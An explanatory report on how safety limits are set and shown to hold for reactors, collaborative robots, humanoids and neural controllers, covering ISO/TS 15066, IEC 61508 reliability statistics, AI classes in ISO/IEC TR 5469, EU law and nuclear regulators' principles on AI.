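A reactor safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as pressure, that protects one of the physical barriers containing the radioactive material. An operator who exceeds the limit must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, find the cause and wait for permission to restart.

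A limiting safety system setting is the value at which automatic equipment acts. The operator must choose it so that this action corrects the situation before the plant reaches the safety limit.

A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. These conditions also cover any variable whose value analysts used as the starting point of an accident calculation. If a plant does not meet such a condition, the operator must shut the plant down or take a remedial step the licence permits.

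The limits are nested because each layer depends on the one inside it. An accident calculation assumes that the plant starts in its permitted operating condition and that the protection equipment works as specified. Analysts then apply a disturbance and follow the variable past the setting to see whether it turns back before the safety limit. The result does not apply if the plant starts outside that condition or the equipment responds more slowly. In the worked plant, a trigger at a true value of 0.62 protects the limit of 0.8 when the backup responds in 0.1 seconds. If wear lengthens the response to 0.2 seconds, x reaches 1.0 before the backup acts, and the robot falls. The response time therefore belongs among the operating conditions, and somebody has to keep testing it. The regulation covers this testing in a separate category called surveillance requirements.

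The limits come directly from the safety analysis. The NRC gives the example of an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, which then becomes the limit in the technical specifications. Some limits combine several variables. The Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial draft study page for the Salem plant in New Jersey, gives one curve for power, pressure and coolant temperature together, and a separate pressure limit of 2,735 pounds per square inch. A joint limit makes sense because water's boiling point depends on its pressure, and fuel overheats when a layer of steam covers it. Operators cannot measure the temperature inside every fuel rod, so the limits apply to quantities they can measure.

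At LaSalle the layers worked in this order, since the automatic shutdown came before the fuel reached its limits.

Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer licensing route for reactors of any technology, also has operating limits. It ties them to whether exceeding them could make a required safety function fail, which suits designs with different barriers. The older rules may also change, because the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing rules on 1 July. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Part 50 is among the parts affected and that the agency hopes to have a final rule ready for its commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

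### How far a robot must stay from a person

In a factory where people work beside a robot arm, the loss is an injured worker and the hazard is a moving arm too close to stop in time. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, expresses this hazard as a protective separation distance, defined as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. This is similar to the example of the car and the wall, except that the person can also move.

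The distance is the sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains what each term covers. If no sensor measures the worker's speed, the specification prescribes a value of 1.6 metres per second for distances above half a metre and 2.0 below, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025). The same paper gives the usual formula for C with flat sensing fields, 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects.

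Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. It needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate, and its sensor detects objects of 40 millimetres.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The worker's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
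| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the sensing field before detection | 8 × (40 − 14) mm | 0.21 |
| Z_d | Error in the worker's measured position | assumed | 0.05 |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | assumed | 0.01 |
| S | | | 1.16 |

The worker's own walking accounts for more than half of the distance, which grows by 0.26 metres for every additional 0.1 seconds of computing. Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate a much larger distance, 2.922 metres, for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second, although they leave out C and both Z terms. Their result rises by 0.9 metres, to 3.822 metres, if the worker approaches at 2.5 instead of 1.6 metres per second, which means that they allowed one second for reacting and stopping. The 2024 revision of the general standard for placing protective devices around machines follows the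 same pattern, which Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* summarises as an approach speed multiplied by a time, plus two allowances.

In control terms, the formula describes a recoverable set in which the worker's motion is the disturbance, bounded at 1.6 metres per second. The guarantee doesn't cover a worker who moves faster than that. A worker running at 2.5 metres per second covers 1.0 metre in the 0.4 seconds that the arm in the table needs to stop. The arm covers 0.25 metres in that time, so the two can collide.

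### Limits on force and pressure

Some tasks require people and robots to touch, so ISO/TS 15066 also limits the force and pressure of a contact, with separate values for different parts of the body. Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more harm through a narrow edge than through a padded surface. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp it against something else.

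A controller cannot wait for a force sensor to detect a collision, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit, which is again a bound on the state. In the simplest model, the body part is a spring of stiffness k, and the robot and the body part together have an effective moving mass μ. The peak force in a transient contact at speed v is v√(μk). With an assumed mass of 5 kilograms and a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the force is 500 newtons for every metre per second of speed. If the limit for that body part were 150 newtons, the arm could move at no more than 0.3 metres per second.

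The force and pressure of a real contact depend on the tool and the arm's pose, so Bricher and Müller measured them. They drove an arm into a measuring device ten times at each of five speeds, and derived a maximum speed for each body part from the stricter limits for clamping. The force limit determined the maximum speed when the arm moved towards the worker, but the pressure limit also mattered when the arm moved downwards and could squeeze a hand.

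### Where a machine can safely come to rest

When something goes wrong, the usual response is to put the machine in a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm and with little or no further control. The safe state is not always obvious. Stopping is normally enough for a free-standing robot arm, but if the arm has clamped somebody's hand against a fixture, stopping keeps the hand trapped.

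In most designs, control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, which is called a trip. But the fuel still produces decay heat, several per cent of full power at first and then gradually less, because the fission products are radioactive. Without cooling, that heat can damage the fuel. Criterion 17 in the Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires two electric power systems, one on the site and one off it, each able to keep the fuel and the coolant boundary within limits if the other fails.

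A balancing robot falls if it loses power, so its designers have to create a safe state, for example by adding a stand or having the robot lower itself to the floor. The controller has to keep working until the robot reaches that state.

The nuclear regulation allows for the same difficulty. If a fuel reprocessing plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must correct the problem or shut down the process concerned, unless doing so would further reduce the margin of safety.

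### What a bound on the state leaves out

A bound works only if it includes the right variables and the measurements are correct. A balancing robot can lean at the same angle whether it is swinging back or falling, so a bound on lean alone treats the two cases alike. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance S_s without changing anything the separation sensor measures.

A person's position is harder to measure than a pressure. Bricher and Müller compared neural networks that locate a worker's body in camera images with a marker-based tracking system. Within 4 metres, the best method located body parts to within 15 centimetres in depth, but at 6 metres some errors exceeded half a metre. In certain poses the recognition method failed to detect a person at all. Z_d can cover an error of 15 centimetres, but no value of Z_d covers a worker the network misses. The tests used only one person, and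 Bricher and Müller state that their system is not certified for use.

Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping S_h when a thermal camera classifies the approaching object as a machine. For an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second, that reduces the required distance from about 3.5 to 1.5 metres. They point out that mistaking a warm vehicle for a person only wastes time. Mistaking a person for a machine removes the worker's largest protection, and the team's wide-angle camera could not distinguish a person from an empty room beyond 2 metres.

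Accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to cut the descent engines on touchdown. The leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements omitted it, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its wheel switches did not register its weight, so the software blocked the thrust reversers, as designed. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, raised the engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

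Leveson's answer is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem and not only as a matter of preventing breakdowns. Analysts first list losses, hazards and constraints. They then draw the whole system as a set of control loops, including the operators and managers, and ask of every control action how it could cause a hazard. Finally they look for reasons why that could happen. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists the ways in which an action can be unsafe, and they are easy to apply to the command that slows an arm down near a worker:

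| The command is | How it could injure the worker |
|---|---|
| Not given | The camera system has not recognised a kneeling worker |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The arm slows while it is pressing on the worker's hand |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It arrives half a second late, when the worker is already within reach |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The arm speeds up again because an engine block briefly hides the worker |

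The last row requires the arm to stay slow until the system has detected the worker leaving, which a bound on the current distance would not include. An engineer can still write this requirement as a bound by adding a state variable for the time since the worker was last detected. STPA is useful here because it identifies the variables that the bound should contain. *FSTPA-I* formalises part of this search. The engineer specifies the state variables, the timing of control actions and the safety constraints, and software could then do much of the hazard identification. The method handles only variables with a limited number of discrete values, so a continuous lean angle has to be divided into ranges, but this is usually enough early in a design.

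According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found in all the comparisons so far, and many more, often at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, though, and their handbook leaves out the individual studies. STPA also depends on what the analysts think of, so a completed table may still omit something. A trained controller makes the final step harder because engineers can't read a trained network, as they could a rule they wrote, to see when it would withhold the command to slow down.

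## How rarely a safety function may fail, and how that is shown

A limit on lean or pressure protects people only if equipment enforces it, and all equipment fails sometimes. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety equipment that contains electronics or software, therefore limits how often such equipment may fail dangerously. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed.

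### From a tolerable risk to an integrity level

The work starts with a risk assessment, in which analysts list the hazardous events, estimate how often each would happen without protection, and decide how often each may happen, which is the tolerable risk. Suppose a trained controller lets the pressure in a boiler rise too far once in 10 years, and the owner will accept a burst vessel at most once in 100,000 years. Protection then has to stop all but one in 10,000 of these events. If a mechanical relief valve sticks one time in 100, an electronic shutdown of the burner has to supply the remaining factor of 100. This calculation assumes that the valve and the shutdown fail independently, but one blocked pipe leading to both the valve and the shutdown's pressure sensor would disable them together.

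The burner shutdown is a safety function, an action that keeps a hazard from causing harm. Engineers divide the work of preventing harm between the valve and the shutdown, a step called allocation, and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to its share.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Chance of failure on each demand (occasional use) |
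|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The right-hand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The burner shutdown may stand idle for a decade and only has to work when the pressure rises, so it needs SIL 2. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same distinction in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider a failure rate appropriate for a system that actively controls a dangerous process, and a probability of failure on demand appropriate for one that acts only when another system gets into trouble.

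The trained controller in this example has no SIL and doesn't need one, because the calculation already uses an assumed failure rate of once in 10 years. An ordinary production controller is a safety function only if somebody claims safety credit for it, meaning that they rely on it working correctly to reach the tolerable risk. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, nobody may claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, about once in 11 years, for a controller that its makers did not develop as safety equipment.

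A balancing robot may not have this option. If nothing else protects a bystander when the robot starts to fall, the balance controller is itself a safety function in continuous use, so the hourly column applies to it.

### Random and systematic failures

Hardware parts wear out and break at unpredictable times, and records from many identical parts give a failure rate. Suppose a shutdown relay sticks at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a stuck relay goes unnoticed for about 4,380 hours on average, so the chance that the relay is stuck when it is needed is about 0.0044, within the SIL 2 range. Monthly tests reduce the chance to about 0.00037, within the SIL 3 range.

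Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance, and every copy of the equipment contains them. Software fails only in this way. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program does not wear out and that its faults are present from the start. Its failures still look random because its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order. A neural controller with frozen weights is software in this sense.

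Bridge builders guard against design errors by making the structure stronger than the expected load requires. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this works poorly for software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load.

Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate a failure rate for hardware and compare it with the table. For software, they follow prescribed development methods, which become stricter as the level rises. A part developed this way has a systematic capability from 1 to 4, but the methods do not produce a failure rate.

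### Three divided by the test time

Another way to justify a failure rate for software is to run it and count the failures. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). When a run has no failures, engineers can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of λ for which that chance is below 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20/t, or about 3/t. After t hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim that the rate is below about 3/t, but not that it is below any smaller value.

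Showing with 95% confidence that a safety function fails at a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, takes 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or 3,400 years. The upper limit of SIL 1 takes 34 years. A fleet of 3,400 robots could collect the hours for SIL 3 in one year if they all ran the same software in conditions typical of its use. If one failure occurs in t hours, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/t to about 4.7/t. Repairing the fault doesn't restore the old bound, because the repair may introduce a new fault. Retraining a network or letting it learn in use raises the same problem.

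Functions used only on demand are much easier to test. By the same reasoning, n demands without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is at most about 3/n, so showing that a function meets the upper limit of SIL 3 takes about 3,000 demands. At ten minutes each, that is three weeks of continuous testing, but the tests have to resemble real emergencies.

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of calculation to aircraft, where the requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The expected time to the first failure is then 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, and it is still 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

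Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's initial belief with data. An observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a million failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see the program run for a million hours without failing.

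Removing faults found in testing does not close the gap either, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones take ever longer to find. After 40 failures of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the faults that earlier researchers had removed from six programs. By that trend, one program would need 23 faults removed to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

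### Ways around the test time

Engineers have proposed several ways to avoid such long tests, each of which replaces test hours with an assumption.

The most obvious way to accumulate enough test hours is to simulate faster than real time. A hundred computers, each running a simulation at 1,000 times real speed, get through 30 million hours in under two weeks. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in this, because a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs per second and designers tend to use all of its capacity. Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges each test recognises every failure. The simulator also has to reproduce everything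 in the real plant that could cause a failure. For example, if the simulated gearbox never wears, no amount of simulation will reveal a fault that appears only in a worn one.

Rare-event sampling needs far fewer runs than ordinary simulation because it deliberately makes failures common, then corrects for this. Suppose pushes on the plant in the worked example, with u = −3x, can exceed the 0.1 assumed earlier. A steady push of more than 2/3 overpowers the actuator. If the strength of a push follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.133, the chance of such a push in one direction is about 3 in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.4 billion runs to estimate this chance with a standard error of 5 per cent. Rare-event sampling instead draws pushes from a bell curve centred on 2/3, so that half the runs fail. It then weights each failure by the ratio of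 the push's likelihood under the original curve to its likelihood under the shifted one. This gives the same precision with about 2,300 runs.

This assumes that the engineer knows the distribution of pushes far out in its tail, where there are hardly any data. If the standard deviation were 0.16 instead of 0.133, the failure would be more than 50 times as likely. The engineer also has to know roughly which conditions cause failures. A network might misbehave at one particular lean under a weak push, and a program that concentrates on strong pushes would probably miss it.

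Engineers can also rely on prior evidence, such as a good record with similar products. If a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their target, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for an observer with no other information gives the next project only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they know of no way to measure that similarity for software. In their example of how strong the prior belief has to be, somebody who needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 has to believe in the million almost from the start.

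A mathematical proof can justify a stronger belief because it is evidence that a whole class of faults is absent. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini proposed expressing such evidence as a probability of perfection. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a stability proof holds for the real machine, and that otherwise the machine would fail once in 100,000 hours. Averaged over both cases, the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The 99 per cent is hard to justify, since a proof covers only the model. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

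Redundancy relies on copies or versions failing independently. Copies of one program don't fail independently, so separate teams write different versions, which vote on the output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second and each fail on one run in a million. If the failures are independent, the voted system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If they are not, its chance of failing within an hour could be as high as about 1 in 100. Long tests may not reveal the difference. If each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and failures coincide 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a century of testing would most likely show no coincident failures, and an engineer who assumed independence would claim a coincident failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

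Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, running 27 versions on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. They accept that diversity improves reliability, but by much less than it would if failures were independent. Neural controllers that different teams trained in the same simulator would share an additional weakness, because any error in the simulator would affect all of them.

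The remaining option is to arrange the plant so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. In the early 1990s, draft guidance for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Some reliability requirements have since become stricter. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to achieve 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier. They also rejected a view others had read into their work, that 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ is a fixed limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, which may have a protection program only a few lines long, and on the available evidence.

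Some practitioners see no point in giving probabilities for design faults and prefer to improve development methods without using numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reply that comparing methods means asking which one leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequencies. In the workshop talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini considered how regulators should view the fact that expensive analyses putting the probability of accidents very low so often prove wrong.

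### Why the development route fits trained networks badly

Most safety software relies on the standard's other route, a controlled development process. The software part of the standard (IEC, 2010) requires developers to specify the safety functions first and then work through set phases. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next version, lists them in order: safety requirements, architecture, detailed design, code, tests of single modules, tests of the modules together, and validation. At each step, developers must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

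The worked plant's controller must push back at full strength whenever the lean exceeds 1/3. If the controller is the rule u = −3x, clipped at −1 and 1, a reviewer can point to the line of code that does this. In a network with 10,000 weights, the weights produce the behaviour together, and no single weight corresponds to the requirement. Testing the parts separately also makes little sense, because a single neuron has no specification. The share of the code that the tests have executed is a common measure of thoroughness, but it is uninformative for a typical network, where a single input runs every multiplication and brings the share to 100 per cent. When a programmer corrects a line of code, the traces show which tests to repeat, but retraining a network can change all the weights and invalidate every earlier test.

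An earlier difficulty is that designers often train a network because they can't write down what it should do. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, but a requirement such as |x| ≤ 0.8 is exact even if the right action in each state is unknown. A learning controller can therefore have a precise specification of results but no trace from that specification to the weights.

Even where the process fits, its effect on failure rates is uncertain. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that there was little hard evidence for the recommended practices. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what they can claim about a finished system after following the practices for a given SIL.

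### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508 and its companions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains very little guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the standard as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry itself is in a table of software architecture techniques and covers only AI used to correct faults. A developer may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, concluded in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the standard contained no usable information on the subject.

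The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, but a third edition is close. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote on the new general part, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its developers achieved. IEC has also revised the annex on equipment "proven in use", adding explanations and examples.

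For AI, the draft uses a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The classes describe how far existing safety standards can cover a technology. The examples here do not come from the report.

| Class | Can engineers show safety with existing standards? | Possible example |
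|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A single gain found by training, such as u = −2.9x |
| II | Not fully, but other known methods can fill the gaps | A small frozen network with a checked stability proof |
| III | No, and no known set of methods fills the gaps | A large network that steers from camera images and keeps learning |

According to the draft scope on BSI's page *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new edition applies to class I software without additional requirements, and to class II software only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope doesn't provide a similar way to cover class III software, although a safety integrity level (SIL) can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

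The technical report also grades AI by use, separating AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that only helps engineers develop one, and from AI outside the function that can affect it indirectly. A trained boiler controller belongs in the last group if its mistakes make the burner shutdown act more often.

For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, the report replaces the path from requirement to code with three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and running the model. Developers set acceptance criteria for each stage. As with conventional software, it is an open question whether meeting these criteria leads to any particular failure rate. The report also warns against letting the controller continue to learn in use, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. It describes several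 protective measures, including a separate supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits.

A technical report only provides information, so ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440, a technical specification with requirements that developers can follow. Its first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI as a tool for designing or checking safety functions, according to the German standards body DIN's page *Artificial intelligence*. Developers have to use the document together with functional safety standards. Another part gives guidance, and another gives worked applications. The part with applications was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the third edition of IEC 61508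 appears before TS 22440 is finished, makers of class II controllers will have to wait for the requirements that their route depends on.

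## What standards and regulators ask of learning controllers

IEC 61508 covers safety equipment in general. A company that sells walking robots, or wants a neural network in a reactor's control system, also has to deal with its own industry's documents, which differ in legal force. An EU regulation or a condition in a nuclear licence is law. An international standard is not binding by itself, but customers write standards into contracts, and EU authorities presume that a machine meets the legal requirements if its maker followed a standard listed for that purpose. Regulators also publish principles and research reports. These have no legal force, but an applicant can learn from them what evidence an inspector is likely to want.

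### Robot arms and ISO 10218

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It absorbed ISO/TS 15066, so the separation distance and the contact limits are now part of the main standard. The new edition also states explicitly the functional safety requirements that the old one left implicit, sorts robots into classes with their own requirements and test methods, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

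For the safety functions with the highest risk, makers of robot arms have to reach SIL 2 with hardware that still works after one fault, or a similar grade on the ISO 13849 scale for machinery. Prather and Keller (2025) describe this requirement in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE. A neural network that performed such a function would have to meet the same limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. Designers usually have an easier option, which is to give the network no safety function and let it plan the arm's movements while separate conventional equipment monitors speed and distance and stops the arm when a person comes too close.

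This works because a robot arm bolted to the floor is normally safe once it stops.

### Machines that fall when they stop

In 2025 the MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, circulated a proposal for a new ISO standard and the reasons for it. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial sites. A two-legged robot carrying boxes in a warehouse therefore had no international safety standard of its own, although companies were already using such machines.

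Prather and Keller's study group traces the gap to the older standards, which assume without saying so that a robot has a fixed base or stays upright on its own. Locking the joints and cutting the power makes an ordinary arm safe, but a walking robot with locked joints may topple. The current humanoids the group surveyed average 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. If such a robot fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second.

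The draft scope of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, defines actively controlled stability as the property of a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, with or without arms, on ground that may vary in height. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft whose consultation had begun. An enquiry draft and further voting normally follow, so the requirements can still change and are not yet binding.

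The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, robots that a person steers continuously, and robots that people ride or wear. It also leaves out nuclear environments, explosive atmospheres and loads such as molten metal, so a walking robot that inspects a reactor building would need a separate safety argument. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a particular workplace.

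### How to measure balance

A safety standard for balancing robots needs a pass mark, but nobody has agreed on what to measure. Prather and Keller's group found three meanings of "stability" in use. Control engineers mean a return to equilibrium. In everyday speech, a stable machine acts without harming anything around it. For humanoids, the word means walking without falling, or at least managing the risk of a fall as people do. In September 2025, no published standard contained a measure of balance for these robots, and no standard test method was designed specifically for humanoids.

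The American standard R15.08-1 for mobile industrial robots does not exclude legged machines and requires stable operation during travel. But it addresses only instability caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482 refers to stability tests for wheelchairs, which cannot step to regain their balance.

The study group suggests testing a robot as it stands still while somebody pushes it, walks over slopes and obstacles, carries loads, handles objects, recovers from a fall and works in physical contact with a person. For the standing test, it proposes recording the largest push the robot withstands, how far it sways and how long it takes to recover. With u = −3x, the plant in the worked example withstands a steady push of up to 2/3 from rest and sways to 0.05 under a push of 0.1. Released from x = 0.8 without a push, it takes 2.2 seconds to come back within 0.05. An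 engineer can calculate these figures for every starting point of this plant, but for a trained network with a dozen state variables, testers would have figures only for the pushes they tried.

The usual safety grades don't suit balance well because a robot can fall while every part works. With a steady disturbance of 0.1, no controller can recover the plant in the worked example from beyond x = 0.9. Suppose a shove too strong to recover from happens once in 10,000 hours in a quiet warehouse and once in 100 hours in a crowded one. The same robot falls a hundred times as often in the crowded warehouse, and in both places far more often than SIL 1 allows. Prather and Keller's group therefore wants evidence of how often a robot succeeds in given conditions, alongside the failure rates of its parts. Makers of automated vehicles already work this way under ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system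 that has not malfunctioned but is inadequate for the situation.

A humanoid can also cause harm while recovering its balance. Many safety standards forbid creating new hazards during a stop, but the robot may have to step sideways or throw out an arm to avoid falling, and could hit someone. Designers can reduce the risk that an actively balancing robot will fall but cannot remove it, so the standard will have to state how much risk is acceptable.

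Until the missing standards are written, each manufacturer carries the whole burden of proof. The study group does not want this to stop the use of humanoids altogether. It recommends gathering experience with robots near people while the standards bodies agree on measures, thresholds and ways for a robot to monitor its own balance.

### Two European laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It allows a learned component to carry a safety function, but an independent body must take part in assessing any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This wording clearly covers a component that keeps learning in use. It is less clear how far it covers a network whose weights the maker has frozen.

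The regulation also requires the control system to keep a machine that changes its own behaviour within its defined task and movement space, and to allow the machine to be corrected at all times. The maker's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The maker must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions.

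These rules leave some room for learning. Suppose the example plant uses u = −Kx, clipped as before, with an update every 0.1 seconds, and a learning program adjusts K while the machine runs. A fixed check keeps K between 2 and 10. Near zero, each update multiplies the state by 1.105 − 0.105K, which is between 0.05 and 0.9 for every K in that range. When the actuator is at its limit, the state also moves towards zero without overshooting. The state therefore shrinks at every update, even if the program picks a new K each time, and the maker can prove this before the machine ships. Finding such a range is much harder with 10,000 weights in place of K.

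The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under EU product law. Providers must make high-risk systems suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Robustness includes resistance to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, such as backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs shape its later inputs. A learning controller faces this risk because its actions determine which states it encounters. For example, a controller that keeps a state variable x near zero collects almost no data about what to do when x is 0.6.

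Under the EU AI Act, a change that the provider planned and described in the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification, but an unplanned change to a learning system may require a new assessment. A 2026 omnibus law amended the Act to delay the start of these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety law.

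### What three nuclear regulators have agreed on

A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator, whatever standard its supplier followed. In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The disclaimer describes them as neither requirements nor guidance, and each regulator can refuse a use of AI that another has accepted.

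The principles sort uses of AI by how much a failure matters and how much the system does on its own. If engineers use AI to help design a safety system, a mistake could be serious, but somebody has time to check the output. With control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised, failure is also serious, but there may not be enough time to check. For these, CNSC, ONR and NRC say that either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it does not.

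The regulators hold that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong for a network with frozen weights, because about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000, however the network works internally. But real reactor emergencies are rare, so the demands would come from a simulator, perhaps the one used to train the network, and retraining would invalidate the result. The regulators' practical conclusion that confidence may have to come from the design of the whole system therefore still holds.

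One approach is to limit the AI's inputs and outputs with conventional equipment. If every output within the limits is safe, an error in the network matters less. For a valve that can safely open anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, clamping the command to that range is enough. Fixed limits work less well for an unstable plant, because whether a command is safe depends on the state. In the example plant, u = 1 is the right command at x = −0.8 and a disastrous one at x = 0.8.

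The regulators also ask applicants to keep the technology as simple as the task allows and to compare a proposed AI system with existing standards to find any gaps. Applicants have to understand how the system might fail, whether the training data suit the plant and how the network's behaviour may drift. In some applications, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify. But if a machine handles radioactive material in a glove box, for example, the lower dose to workers may outweigh a negligible risk that the machine damages the box.

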